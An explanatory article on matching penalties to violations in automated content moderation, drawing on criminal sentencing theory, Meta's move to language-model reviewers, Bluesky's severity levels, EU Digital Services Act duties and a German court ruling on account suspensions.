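# Proportionate penalties in automated content moderation

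## How automated moderation turns a violation into a penalty

Content moderation is deciding what users may post on an online platform and what happens when they break the rules. Social networks, video sites, games and online marketplaces all do it, and on platforms as large as Facebook, software makes most of the decisions. In each case, the platform decides whether a user broke a rule and, if so, which penalty to apply. A penalty is any burden the platform places on the user or the post because of the violation, from a warning to a permanent ban, which closes the account with no end date. Most public argument concerns the first decision, namely what the rules should forbid and who should set them. The second raises the problem that criminal lawyers call proportionality, which is how well the severity of a penalty fits the offense.

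### One comment, from score to appeal

Suppose two friends play for rival amateur football teams. Two days before the match, one comments on the other's Facebook photo, "You're dead on Saturday." Facebook forbids threats of violence, but the comment alone is not enough to tell whether it is one.

An automated moderator, meaning any software that decides on violations or penalties with little or no human review, reads the comment first. It may be a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to sort posts into categories, or a large language model, the kind of general text system that runs chatbots. Here it gives the comment a score of, say, 0.8, meaning an estimated 80% probability that the comment breaks the rule on threats. This score is the moderator's confidence. Severity is a separate measure of how serious the violation is, judged by the harm done or risked and by the user's blame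 for it. A real death threat is very severe, so the football comment combines high possible severity with middling confidence. A copied-and-pasted advert for cheap sunglasses is almost certainly spam but not very serious. A platform that treats confidence as severity will give the harshest penalties to the violations its software recognises most easily.

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system uses that prediction to determine whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*. The simplest version of that second system uses thresholds. For example, with invented cut-offs, it might delete everything that scores above 0.95, send everything between 0.6 and 0.95 for review and leave the rest alone. The football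 comment would then join the review queue, which Meta orders by severity, how fast users are sharing a post and how likely the post is to break a rule.

If the reviewer reads the comment as a threat and removes it, the user may also get a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards heavier penalties on the account. Under the rules in Meta's *Counting strikes*, whether a removal leads to a strike depends on the severity of the post, its context and when the user posted it. Meta removes a post in which someone publishes their own bank details, to prevent fraud, but doesn't give them a strike. By contrast, a user can lose their account for a single post of child sexual exploitation material. The footballer's case falls between these two. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, a first strike for most violations brings only a warning, and later strikes take away features for longer periods.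 The user can also appeal.

A platform makes at least four decisions about a single comment: whether to remove it, whether to record it, whether to restrict the account, and whether to reverse any of these actions. The user bears their combined effect, which can be harsh even when each decision is mild.

The removal was right if the footballer meant the threat. If it was banter, the removal is a false positive, a penalty for a user or post that broke no rule. Leaving up a real threat would be a false negative, a violation that goes unpenalised. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite.

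Precision is the share of penalised items that broke a rule. If Facebook removes 1,000 comments as threats and 910 of them were threats, precision is 91%, and the other 90 were removed by mistake. According to Meta's *Precision*, the company estimates this figure by having people re-label samples of the content it has acted on. Meta put the average for Facebook at around 91% at the end of June 2026.

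When scores are calibrated, 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 break the rule, and the same holds for every other score. If the platform removes every comment that scores at least *t*, precision equals the average score of the removed comments, so it cannot fall below *t* and will usually be well above it. A threshold of 0.8 could easily give a precision of 91%. But one in five of the comments scoring exactly 0.8 is still innocent, so the people who wrote them face a higher risk of wrongful removal than the overall precision suggests.

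A more important limitation for penalties is that precision does not measure their severity. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) presents precision as a measure of over-enforcement, but over-enforcement includes both penalising what the rules allow and penalising a real violation more heavily than it warrants. Suppose the footballer did mean to frighten his friend a little, and Meta closed his account permanently. The removal would count as correct, and the calculation would not include the ban.

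### The range of penalties

The obvious responses are to delete the comment or close the account, and platforms usually build these first, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), whose members work in moderation. In *Content Moderation Remedies*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2021) listed some three dozen penalties, each used by at least one service, and sorted them into five groups. The examples below are his, and the last column applies each group to the football comment.

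| Group | Real example | For the football comment |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Facebook put a warning screen in front of graphic photos and videos | Facebook deletes the comment or covers it with a notice |
| Account | YouTube froze new uploads for seven days after a strike | The user cannot comment for a week |
| Visibility | Reddit kept "quarantined" communities out of its search and recommendations | The comment sinks to the bottom of the thread |
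| Money | Google withheld accrued earnings from publishers who broke its advertising rules | No effect, unless the user earns money on Facebook |
| Other | Moderators of a Christian forum on Reddit paired abusive users with mediators in private chatrooms | Facebook asks for an apology or, if the threat looks credible, tells the police |

Goldman's list groups its options by what a platform acts on, not by severity. The "Account" group runs from the loss of a verification badge to termination, and a video maker who lives on advertising might well prefer a week's suspension to a month without revenue. The list therefore gives platforms more options without measuring how severe each one is.

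Goldman's argument for a wider range of remedies starts with a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In May 2019 someone slowed down footage of her so that she seemed drunk. Twitter left the video up and YouTube removed it. Facebook kept it and showed users a notice with links to fact-checks before they shared it. Critics attacked Facebook for not removing the video, but Goldman took its response as a sign that the usual choice between removing content and doing nothing was too narrow. He thinks removal became the standard remedy largely because it suited lawmakers, who wrote it into American and European laws around 2000. Any service can remove content, and anyone can check that it has done so.

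Removing a post also leaves its replies without context, breaks links to it, and destroys evidence, including evidence that some victims of harassment would rather keep. Closing an account deletes the user's innocent posts along with the bad one, and can lock the user out of other services that rely on the same login. Goldman adds that lighter penalties suit cases of doubt. A platform that suspects a violation but cannot prove it can attach a warning and wait for more facts, which does less harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

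Most of this is a persuasive case for having options, but the evidence that they work is weaker. One of the larger trials Goldman describes, the Copyright Alert System, was an American scheme agreed in 2011 under which internet providers warned subscribers accused of illegal file-sharing and then imposed graded penalties on those who kept going. Providers chose very different maximum penalties. Comcast made subscribers watch a video, while Cablevision could suspend them for up to 48 hours. The scheme closed after operating for four years without giving copyright owners what they wanted. Goldman blames its design, since it set providers against their own paying customers for the benefit of an outside industry. That may be right, but his position still rests on argument and example, and he says himself that the best combinations of penalties will have to be found by experiment.

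He also concedes that a menu of penalties has drawbacks. If a reviewer spends one minute on each case and choosing a penalty takes ten seconds more, the workload rises by a sixth. Every extra option also creates another chance for two reviewers to treat the same comment differently. The added workload matters less when software chooses the penalty, because a longer menu takes a program almost no extra time, but the concern about consistency remains.

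### How much of this AI now decides

Software did most content moderation well before the current language models. By October 2023, Meta was removing millions of posts and accounts a day, mostly automatically, and for most kinds of violation its technology found over 90% of the offending content before any user reported it, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. People handled much of what the software could not settle, and the football comment would have gone to them.

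In 2026 Meta began handing that remainder to language models too, under a plan it announced in March. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a new model takes over only after it has consistently outperformed the existing methods in tests, which include comparing its decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. The company reported that in early trials one system caught more than twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as human teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still write the rules and make certain decisions, including the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account.

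Meta's announcement, quoted in San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*, described deployment "over the next few years", but the pace has been quicker than that suggests. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) summarises *Financial Times* findings that, by June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of 2026. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), insiders told the newspaper that the main motive was to help pay for Meta's AI investments, which Meta denies.

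Meta's stated reason is quality. It told the *Financial Times* that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. The claim deserves to be taken seriously, since reviewers who get through a case a minute make many mistakes. But a 13% reduction means 13 fewer errors per 1,000 cases if reviewers get 100 wrong, and only two or three fewer if they get 20 wrong. Errors are also measured against someone's judgment. Meta trained the models on reviewers' past decisions, so if its testers used senior reviewers' judgments as the standard, any habit of judgment that those reviewers share with the training data would have counted as accuracy. Both figures also concern how well the models find violations, not whether they choose better penalties.

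Some employees are less confident than the company and have warned that the change is moving too fast and with too little oversight. One insider said that the models still remove harmless posts or quietly hide them from other users, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. heise also reports a complaint about inadequate measures of performance, which Meta rejects. After the March announcement, Aswad, Carozza and their fellow co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, but noted that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Banter between footballers falls into this category. The co-chairs also asked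 Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight.

A software fault in automated moderation can also affect everyone at once, whereas a tired reviewer misjudges comments one at a time. In late 2025, a single bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

Timing can matter as much as number. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, at the height of a national day of action meant to encourage early voting. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not get back in for several hours. Meta first cited unusually high rates of posting and sharing. The next day it said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that its automated protections had acted wrongly. A 90-minute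 suspension would ordinarily be a nuisance, but on that day it took away much of what the account was for, so the length of a suspension is a poor guide to its severity. Meta seems to accept this where elections are concerned. Wallace reports that when Brazil's electoral court pressed Meta that same month over restrictions on President Lula's campaign, the measures Meta listed included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

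The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that Wallace cites, found in October 2026 that other platforms, too, increasingly use automated and crowdsourced systems instead of human oversight, and have disclosed little about how these systems work or how they test them.

Goldman lists the factors a moderation system should weigh when it sets a penalty. They include the severity of the violation, confidence that it happened, cost, consistency, the community's own ability to correct the offender, the effects on other people, the chance of preventing a repeat without losing the user, and any further punishment the penalty may lead to elsewhere, such as the loss of a job. He declines to rank them because he thinks none is best in the abstract. But the people who build an automated moderator have to decide how much each factor counts before the footballer posts anything, and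 write that decision into a threshold, a strike rule or an instruction to a language model.

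## Matching the penalty to the seriousness of the violation

Judges, like the designers of an automated moderator, must decide how much each of the many facts about a case should affect the penalty. One influential answer is that the severity of the crime should count most. In *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, the penal theorist von Hirsch defends this answer by arguing that punishment expresses blame. A fine and a tax both take people's money, but only the fine expresses disapproval. Harsher punishments express more blame, so a court that punishes a shoplifter more heavily than an armed robber treats the shoplifter as more blameworthy. Von Hirsch thinks this is unfair even if it reduces crime.

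Proportionality in this sense is backward-looking and compares the punishment with what the person did. Human-rights lawyers use the same word for a forward-looking comparison between a measure and its purpose, which includes asking whether a milder measure would work. The two comparisons can give different results. A month's suspension might be the mildest penalty that would stop a particular user from making rude comments, and still be far more than rudeness deserves.

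### Ranking penalties and fixing the scale

Suppose a platform suspends users for one day for an insult, seven days for a threat, and 30 days for publishing someone's home address and urging others to attack them. Ordinal proportionality concerns how these penalties compare with each other. Von Hirsch's account, together with the summary in *Commensurability and Crime Prevention*, gives three requirements:

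- **Parity:** equally serious violations get equally harsh penalties.
- **Ranking:** a more serious violation gets a harsher penalty.
- **Spacing:** the gaps between penalties reflect the gaps in severity. If a threat is much worse than an insult, suspensions of one day and two days would have the right order but the wrong spacing.

Multiplying every suspension by 12 would give 12 days for an insult, 84 for a threat and 360 for the published address. The order and relative spacing would not change, so the new scale would meet the ordinal test equally well, but 12 days for one insult seems excessive. Cardinal proportionality excludes such scales by requiring a reasonable relation between each penalty and the violation. According to *Retributivism and Proportionality*, ten years in prison would be too much for a pickpocket even in a system that ranked every crime correctly.

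Von Hirsch concedes that the cardinal test is much less exact. We cannot determine by reasoning alone whether armed robbery deserves two years or three, because the amount of blame a sentence expresses is partly a convention. He still argues for keeping the whole scale moderate. As penalties rise, people obey more from fear, and the moral message that the act was wrong matters less.

The criminologist Morris (1977), in *Towards Principled Sentencing*, gave desert a smaller role. He held that no sentence should exceed what the crime deserves, and that within that limit courts should impose the least restrictive sentence that serves their purposes. He treated equality as only one value among several, so similar offenders could justly get different sentences. This view became known as limiting retributivism. Some versions add a lower limit, so that desert sets a range and other aims determine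 the sentence within it. Frase (2003), in *Limiting Retributivism*, argued that almost all American states already sentence people in roughly this way.

The disagreement matters for platforms because software can easily predict who will break the rules again. Suppose two users post equally nasty insults, and a model estimates the chance of a repeat at 10% for one and 70% for the other. If an insult deserves anything from a warning to a three-day suspension, a limiting retributivist could warn the first user and suspend the second for three days. Von Hirsch would penalize both equally, because a harsher penalty would mark the second user as more to blame for the same act. He would let the platform consider the risk only when choosing between penalties that are about equally severe.

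A wide range also leaves room for arbitrary choices. Morris himself cited an experiment in which fifty federal judges sentenced the same twenty cases from written reports. In one case, the sentences ranged from three to twenty years.

Critics doubt that desert can restrain punishment. Ristroph (2006), in *Desert, Democracy, and Sentencing Reform*, argued that the idea is elastic, since many people concluded that offenders deserved longer sentences as American sentences grew. She also called it opaque, because racial bias or disgust can shape a judgment of desert without anyone noticing. Berman (2020) adds that philosophers who agree on proportionality still disagree about what makes an offence serious and whether a penalty can be disproportionately lenient. A platform that only tells a language model to choose a "proportionate" penalty leaves these questions open, so it also has to specify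 which facts count and what the lightest and heaviest penalties are.

### Harm, blame and what the software can see

Von Hirsch, too, divides seriousness into harm and blame, which he calls culpability. To compare different kinds of harm, he asks how much each typically damages a person's quality of life, including in non-financial ways. Culpability depends largely on the offender's state of mind. Someone who acts on purpose, knowingly or recklessly is more to blame than someone who is merely careless.

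A user calls a stranger a racist slur, and the stranger then posts, "Someone called me this today", with the word spelled out. Both use the same word, but the stranger is reporting abuse and deserves no blame. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2024) write in *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* that Instagram's rules allow people to share hate speech to challenge it if they make that intent clear. They explain that intent is difficult to judge because it is a state of mind, not a feature of the text. One classifier they discuss, ToxicBert, flagged as threatening a joke about killing someone for leaving the dishes again.

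Some of the missing evidence is on the platform. A moderator could check the quotation marks, the rest of the conversation, and the abusive message that the second user received. Wang and colleagues criticise systems that judge short texts in isolation, and a language model that receives the whole thread has more evidence to use. But the platform has no record of abuse that happened offline, such as on a bus.

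In a second pair of cases, two users post the false claim that a herbal tea cures diabetes. One shares it because a cousin sent it, and the other sells the tea. If each post leads the same number of readers to stop taking their insulin, the harm is the same. The seller looks more culpable, and the software has useful evidence of selling, such as a price, a shop link or payments for advertising. None of it proves that the seller knows the claim is false, since people sell remedies they believe in. It would be better evidence of knowledge if the platform had already shown the user a correction, but a stubborn believer and a fraudster might both post the claim again even after seeing one.

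Audience size is the easiest of these facts to observe, but using it fairly is hard. Suppose one viewer in 100,000 acts on the tea advice and comes to harm. Ten views would then lead to an expected 0.0001 injuries, and a million views to ten. But the platform's own recommendation system may have supplied most of those views. If a post by a user with ten followers suddenly spreads, it causes more harm than expected, but the user is no more to blame. The number of followers at the time of posting is therefore a better guide to culpability than the number of views, though views are a better guide to harm. A penalty based on views would also be heavier for users whose posts the software was slow to catch, because those posts would have had longer to gather views.

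### Do platform penalties have to be deserved?

All of this assumes that a theory of criminal sentencing applies to online platforms. The argument that it does has three premises: a penalty that expresses blame should match the blame the person deserves, platforms' penalties express blame, and at least some violations of platform rules are wrongs for which people deserve blame. If all three hold, the penalties for those violations should match their severity.

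A platform's penalties can be unfair even though it is not a state. It cannot imprison anyone, and its power over users usually rests on a different basis from a state's. *The Authority to Moderate* (Kashyap and Formosa, 2023) identifies private ownership as the most popular justification for moderation. On this view, the company may decide what happens on the platform because it owns it. But the right to penalise people does not settle how severe the penalties should be. Scheid notes that people also speak of parents and school principals punishing children, although he leaves open whether all such uses share a core meaning. Von Hirsch's premise does not need a common definition, because he treats blame as part of ordinary moral life and punishment as one form of it. For example, a teacher who gives one pupil detention and another a smile for the same prank is treating them unfairly.

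Another objection is that platforms don't punish anyone. On this view, a company that closes an account is refusing service, as a restaurant might. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics applied this view to Twitter's ban on Donald Trump, reasoning that if Twitter were a company like any other, it could permissibly refuse him service over a real worry about further violence. Many people would answer that a network with over 300 million monthly users is different. American law has long dealt with exclusion from utilities and common carriers (businesses such as railways that serve the general public), and the law professor Sitaraman draws on that history to ask who may exclude whom, for what reasons and how.

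Closing an account can deprive a trader of most of their customers, or cut someone off from relatives who use no other platform. Those losses are a good reason to demand a justification, but they do not make the closure a punishment. A platform that raised its fees might drive out the same trader without blaming them for anything. Desert depends on the message attached to the loss. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), a fiercely critical account of moderation at Twitter, OpenAI and Pinterest, reports that all three publicly claim to care only about safe content while threatening users with banishment. Even a reader who finds that account too harsh can accept that a notice accusing someone of hate speech, with a strike attached, is different from an error message. By contrast, a limit on how many comments anyone can post in an hour implies no blame, so desert has little bearing on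 it.

The third premise is true of only some rules. Threatening a neighbour is wrong on any website, but posting a legal nude photograph where the platform forbids nudity may be only a breach of house rules. Meta removes users' own bank details without issuing a strike, which fits this distinction because these users have endangered only themselves. Desert therefore gives a strong reason to rank penalties for threats, harassment and fraud. For house rules, it mainly gives a reason to avoid describing or penalising a mistake as a moral failing.

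Even where blame is appropriate, von Hirsch wants it to address people who can think about what they did. They may feel remorse and stop, or argue that the act was not wrong. A notice that names neither the post nor the rule gives them no chance to do either. Earlier research summarised in *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) also found that explaining a removal can make the offender see it as fairer and want to keep taking part. In *A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory*, Brooks (2025) identifies three problems with how von Hirsch's theory justifies and distributes punishment, and argues that not all of them can be solved.

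### Repair instead of punishment

Even a proportionate suspension may do nothing for the person the user abused. *Empowering Online Harm Survivors to Addressing Harm with a Restorative Justice Approach* criticises bans and removals for excluding survivors from decisions and leaving their needs unmet. Restorative justice starts from those needs. According to Brookings' *The promise of restorative justice in addressing online harm*, it tries to return the victim and the community to where they were before the offence. It grew out of practices such as meetings between victims and offenders. Transformative justice, a related idea, aims to change the community so that the harm does not happen again.

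Xiao, Jhaver and Salehi, in *Addressing Interpersonal Harm in Online Gaming Communities*, explored the approach through interviews with 23 people. *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools* (2025) describes ApoloBot, a program designed to apply part of the approach by helping people apologise to each other on the chat service Discord. The researchers interviewed moderators about the design, then interviewed some of them again after they had used ApoloBot in their own communities. Such interviews can show what people want from a tool like this and what hinders its use, but not whether it reduces abuse.

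Repair also needs a particular victim and an offender willing to take part. The footballer could apologise to his friend, but someone running 500 spam accounts has nobody in particular to apologise to. And an apology that a platform demands before restoring an account is itself a penalty, so the platform still has to decide whether it is proportionate.

Some video creators use a more public method, the "pin of shame", in which they pin an offensive comment to the top of the discussion for everyone to answer. In interviews for *The Pin of Shame* (2025), creators liked that onlookers could see the original remark, the criticism and any apology. The paper also cites an online experiment by Sasse and Grossklags in which bystanders judged silently deleting sexist content less fair than leaving it visible and arguing against it. But nobody sets the size of this penalty, so the same remark might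 attract five replies on a small channel and 5,000 on a large one.

### What people think fits

The best evidence on how the public would match penalties to violations comes from *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog et al., 2023). It reports a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented cases whose details vary at random. Each of 2,564 Americans judged 16 cases in late 2021, all involving misinformation about elections, vaccines, the Holocaust or climate change. The cases also varied in who posted the misinformation, that person's party and number of followers, whether the claim was false or only misleading, whether the person had done it before, and what happened as a result. For each case, participants chose whether to remove the posts and whether to leave the account alone, warn its owner, or suspend it temporarily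 or indefinitely.

The 40,845 judgments let the researchers estimate how much each detail mattered by changing it and averaging over the others. The figures below are changes in percentage points, with temporary and indefinite suspension counted together.

| Change in the case | Removing the posts | Suspending the account |
|---|---|---|
| From no harmful consequences to severe ones | +9 | +19 |
| From a first offence to a repeated one | +4 | +17 |
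| From climate change denial to Holocaust denial | +13 | +16 |

Severity and repetition had much larger effects on the penalty for the account than on the decision to remove the post. Respondents seem to have treated these as separate decisions and to have wanted more reason to act against a person than against a post. They chose to remove the posts in most cases on every topic, from 58% for climate change denial to 71% for Holocaust denial, but their most common choice for the account was a warning. The poster's identity and party made little difference, as did whether the claim was false or merely misleading.

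The researchers interpret the results as support for judging moderation by its consequences. But desert theory also counts harm, so the results fit both views. Repetition is also ambiguous, because people may have taken it as a sign of bad intent or as a source of more harm.

In the election cases, the severe outcome was a violent demonstration in which five people died. The medium outcome, a peaceful demonstration, had no effect on either decision. Respondents were told that the posts had led to these events, but Kozyreva and colleagues acknowledge that such links are much harder to establish in real life. An automated moderator that acts within minutes of a post can only estimate the risk, because the demonstration has not happened yet. It would therefore usually lack information about the outcome, which was the strongest influence on respondents' choice to suspend.

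A later experiment produced a pattern close to the distinction between ordinal and cardinal proportionality. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) showed invented posts about racial and ethnic groups to 3,357 Americans. The posts ranged from criticism through incivility and dehumanising language to incitement. Both Democrats and Republicans became more likely to remove the posts and deactivate the account as the language got worse. They disagreed about how much to moderate overall, and Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 points more willing to act in most kinds of case. Ristroph reports that, in research on crime, people similarly rank offences fairly consistently but differ widely on how many years each deserves. Surveys can therefore help a platform rank violations, but they are a weak basis for choosing between a one-day suspension and a 12-day one.

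People also prefer different penalties for different kinds of content. Jhaver (2024), in *Bans vs. Warning Labels*, asked 1,023 American adults what a platform should do with whole communities that often break its rules. For hate speech, 45% preferred a ban and 44% a warning label. For sexually explicit content, 29% preferred a ban and 62% a label. Jhaver concludes that penalties should be proportionate to the offence, although only 79 of the 434 people who gave usable written reasons asked for that kind of nuance. Banning a community also affects members who broke no rule, so these answers may not apply to penalties for individual accounts.

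### Bluesky's four levels

In November 2025, the social network Bluesky, which then had 40 million users, described a system that gives each violation one of four severity levels (*Updates to Our Moderation Process*, 2025).

| Level | Violations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | Threats or encouragement of immediate real-world harm, or repeated conduct showing that the user means to abuse the service | Permanent ban at once |
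| High risk | Other grave violations that put a person or group at risk of harm | "Higher" |
| Moderate risk | Violations that make the community less safe | "Medium" |
| Low risk | Violations where education is the priority | "Lower" |

On Bluesky, repeated violations lead to suspensions and eventually a permanent ban. The company also promised to tell users which rule they had broken, how severe the violation was, how many violations they had accumulated, how close they were to the next penalty and when any suspension would end. This gives users much of what von Hirsch thinks blame should provide, because they can understand the accusation and respond to it.

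The scheme ranks its levels clearly, but it is impossible to check how far apart their penalties are. "Higher", "medium" and "lower" could mean suspensions of 30 days, seven days and one day, or of three days, two days and one. Only the top level has a definite penalty, and the boundary just below it depends heavily on the word "immediate". If the footballer's "You're dead on Saturday" was a sincere threat, it could lead to a permanent ban, while "One day you'll pay for this" might bring a suspension of unstated length. The top level also gives the same penalty to people who incite violence and people who persistently abuse the service, who might include spammers.

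Culpability is the larger omission. Bluesky rates severity by potential harm, and its published levels mention intent only at the highest level, for abuse of the platform. The person who passed on a cousin's message about the tea and the person who sold the tea could receive the same rating, because their posts carry the same risk. The levels do not mention audience size either, though a moderator could treat it as part of potential harm. Bluesky's staff may well consider both culpability and audience size in practice, but software that followed only the published levels would have no instruction to do so.

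## Using the least restrictive penalty that works

A platform can rank violations by harm and blame and still not know whether a milder penalty would have worked just as well. Judges in human-rights and constitutional cases ask that question when a government limits someone's freedom, and European lawmakers and courts have begun to apply versions of this test to online platforms.

*Sanctions on digital platforms* (Marique and Marique, 2019) sets out the proportionality test in four steps. A decision-maker should act only if the aim is legitimate, the measure helps to achieve it (suitability), a less intrusive measure would not achieve it (necessity), and the benefit justifies the burden (balance, or proportionality in the strict sense).

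### One suspension in four steps

Suppose a user writes "You're disgusting, nobody wants to look at you" under a stranger's holiday photo, and the platform suspends the account for seven days.

Protecting the stranger from abuse is a legitimate aim, unlike silencing a critic of the company. The week-long suspension is suitable if it helps protect the stranger at all. It probably does, because the user would need a second account to comment during that week. Withholding advertising income would be unsuitable if the user earned none.

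A penalty is necessary only if no milder option, such as a warning or a one-day suspension, works as well. Suppose that out of every 100 users who post a harassing comment, 20 harass someone again after a warning, 10 after a one-day suspension and 10 after a seven-day suspension. The seven-day suspension then fails the test, because one day works as well. If only 8 harass someone again after the seven-day suspension, it passes.

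A longer suspension still has to pass the last step of the test. For every 100 people suspended, the longer suspensions stop two more from offending again than one-day suspensions do, but they add 600 days of suspension in total, or 300 for each person stopped. That looks far too long if those two people would each have posted one more rude comment, but it might be reasonable if they would have started stalking someone. The test requires a platform to weigh the extra days against the harm prevented, but it doesn't specify how many days a given harm justifies.

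The result also depends on how the platform describes its aim. If the aim is to protect this one stranger, preventing the user from contacting her may be enough, which would make the suspension unnecessary. If the aim is to protect everyone, that measure is too weak, because the user can pick another target. Marique and Marique acknowledge the common criticism that proportionality looks neutral even though value judgments can enter at every step. They also report the usual defence, that the test makes decision-makers explain their reasoning so that others can challenge it.

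Whether a penalty is necessary is also partly a question of fact, which a platform can answer only by comparing what users do after different penalties. A language model that reads a single comment doesn't have this comparison unless the platform provides it.

Marique and Marique examine the legal scholar Mart Susi's "internet balancing formula", which tries to resolve conflicts between privacy and free expression with arithmetic. One side adds up scores for a person's vulnerability online, the intrusion into their privacy and the time that has passed. The other adds up scores for the public interest, whether the person is a public figure and how the publisher obtained the information. Both sides also include a score for "empathy". Marique and Marique object that vulnerability always scores 1, although some people are more exposed than others. They also object that empathy has the same value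 on both sides, which means it cannot change which total is larger. The formula is meant to decide whether information may appear online, and it doesn't cover how long someone should lose their account for posting it.

### When necessity and desert disagree

Suppose the user deletes the comment within the hour and sends the stranger a sincere apology. The comment might still be cruel enough to deserve a seven-day suspension. But if the user is very unlikely to do it again, a warning protects the stranger equally well and the suspension is unnecessary. Von Hirsch's requirement of parity is a reason to suspend the user anyway, since other people who post equally cruel comments get seven days. The platform could also argue that the suspension discourages other users, but that is a different aim from protecting the stranger, and the platform would need evidence that other users notice.

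The opposite problem can arise if the person who passed on a cousin's message about herbal tea and diabetes honestly believes it and posts it 30 more times, despite removals, corrections and warnings. Ignoring the warnings makes them somewhat more to blame, but still less than a seller who knowingly promotes a fake cure. If readers are giving up insulin and only a three-month suspension would stop the posts, the suspension may be both necessary and harsher than an honest believer deserves.

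A platform can respect both limits by never imposing a harsher penalty than the user deserves or the purpose requires. This is close to Morris's view of sentencing. Some harmful posting will then continue unless the platform finds a measure that implies little blame, such as holding this user's posts about diabetes for review before publishing them.

### The duties in EU law

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms since 2022, makes proportionality a legal duty. Under Article 14(4), companies must act "in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner" when they apply and enforce the restrictions in their terms. They must also have due regard to the rights and legitimate interests of everyone involved, including users' freedom of expression. The duty covers restrictions on what users post, from demoting a comment to closing an account, and small companies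 are not exempt.

Article 14(4) does not define "proportionate" or list the four steps. It protects all parties, so the suspended user could invoke it against a penalty that is too harsh, and the stranger in the photo could invoke it against one too weak to protect her. Grippo (2024) goes a little further in *Regulating content moderation on social media to safeguard freedom of expression*, a report for a committee of the Council of Europe, which is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. She describes suspending or closing an account as a step for "extreme cases" and urges companies to avoid restricting expression unnecessarily. The report's draft resolution is a recommendation that companies have no duty to follow.

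Article 23 is more specific and much narrower. Platforms must suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content", but only for a reasonable period and after a prior warning. Content is manifestly illegal if a layperson can see that it is illegal without any substantive analysis. Platforms must also stop processing reports and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, again for a reasonable period and after a warning. Micro and small companies are exempt from Article 23 unless regulators have designated their platform as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

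Before suspending anyone, the platform must assess the individual case in the light of all the relevant facts it has. These must include at least:

- the absolute number of manifestly illegal items the user posted in a given period
- their share of everything the user posted in that period
- the gravity of the misuse, including the nature of the illegal content and its consequences
- the user's intention, where the platform can identify it.

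The number of illegal posts and their share of an account's total posts are more informative together than either is alone. Ten illegal posts out of 20 suggest an account devoted to them, while ten out of 10,000 could be the occasional lapses of a very busy user. But if only the share counted, someone whose only posts were ten illegal ones could reduce it from 100% to 1% by adding 990 legal posts.

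Software can easily calculate both figures once the manifestly illegal posts are identified. An account's strike count is a poor substitute because platforms also give strikes for lawful posts that break their own rules. Gravity and intention are harder to assess. They concern harm and blame, which matter in deciding what penalty a user deserves, so Article 23 combines the two meanings of proportionality.

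Platforms must explain their policy in their terms of service, with examples of the facts they consider when identifying misuse and deciding how long a suspension lasts. The Act gives no figure for "frequently" or "reasonable". One platform might suspend users for seven days after three illegal posts and another for 30 days after ten, and each would have to justify its choice.

Most of the penalties in Goldman's list fall outside Article 23. Strikes, demotion, withheld earnings, permanent bans and suspensions for lawful posts are governed by the platform's own terms, subject to Article 14(4) and other laws. The Act's introductory recitals also leave platforms free to adopt stricter measures for manifestly illegal content related to serious crimes, such as child sexual abuse material. A platform may close an account that posts such content without first suspending it temporarily.

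The seven-day suspension for the comment on the holiday photo also rests on the platform's terms, since a single comment is not frequent misconduct and may not be illegal. The user could still demand reasons, complain to the platform and go to an outside dispute body under Articles 17, 20 and 21.

### Account restrictions in court

In *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (2026), the Higher Regional Court in Munich (OLG München) considered a series of penalties against one Facebook user. Facebook had removed three of his posts, two in December 2021 and one in June 2022, and restricted his account for 30 days each time. It disabled the account in September 2022. He lost his first case, reported in LG Landshut's *Erfolglose Klage wegen Deaktivierung eines Social-Media-Nutzerkontos* (2024), where the judges held that repeated violations could justify permanent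 closure.

On appeal, the Munich judges ordered Facebook to restore the account and all three posts. They accepted that a platform may forbid some lawful speech and suspend people who break its rules. But they followed two 2021 decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which require platforms to commit to a fair procedure in their terms. A platform must tell the user promptly after removing a post and before suspending an account. It must also give its reason, let the user respond and then decide again.

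Facebook's terms contained no such commitment, so the clauses that allowed removals and suspensions were void. Facebook therefore had no contractual right to impose these penalties, even if the posts had broken its rules. To disable an account permanently, a platform must also prove that it had an important reason.

The judges balanced the man's fundamental rights against Facebook's and concluded that he was entitled to a hearing. They did not hold that 30 days was too long for what he had posted. The ruling also concerned terms from 2018, which Meta revised in 2022. The order to restore the account came almost three and a half years after Facebook had disabled it, so the user had already borne most of the burden of losing it.

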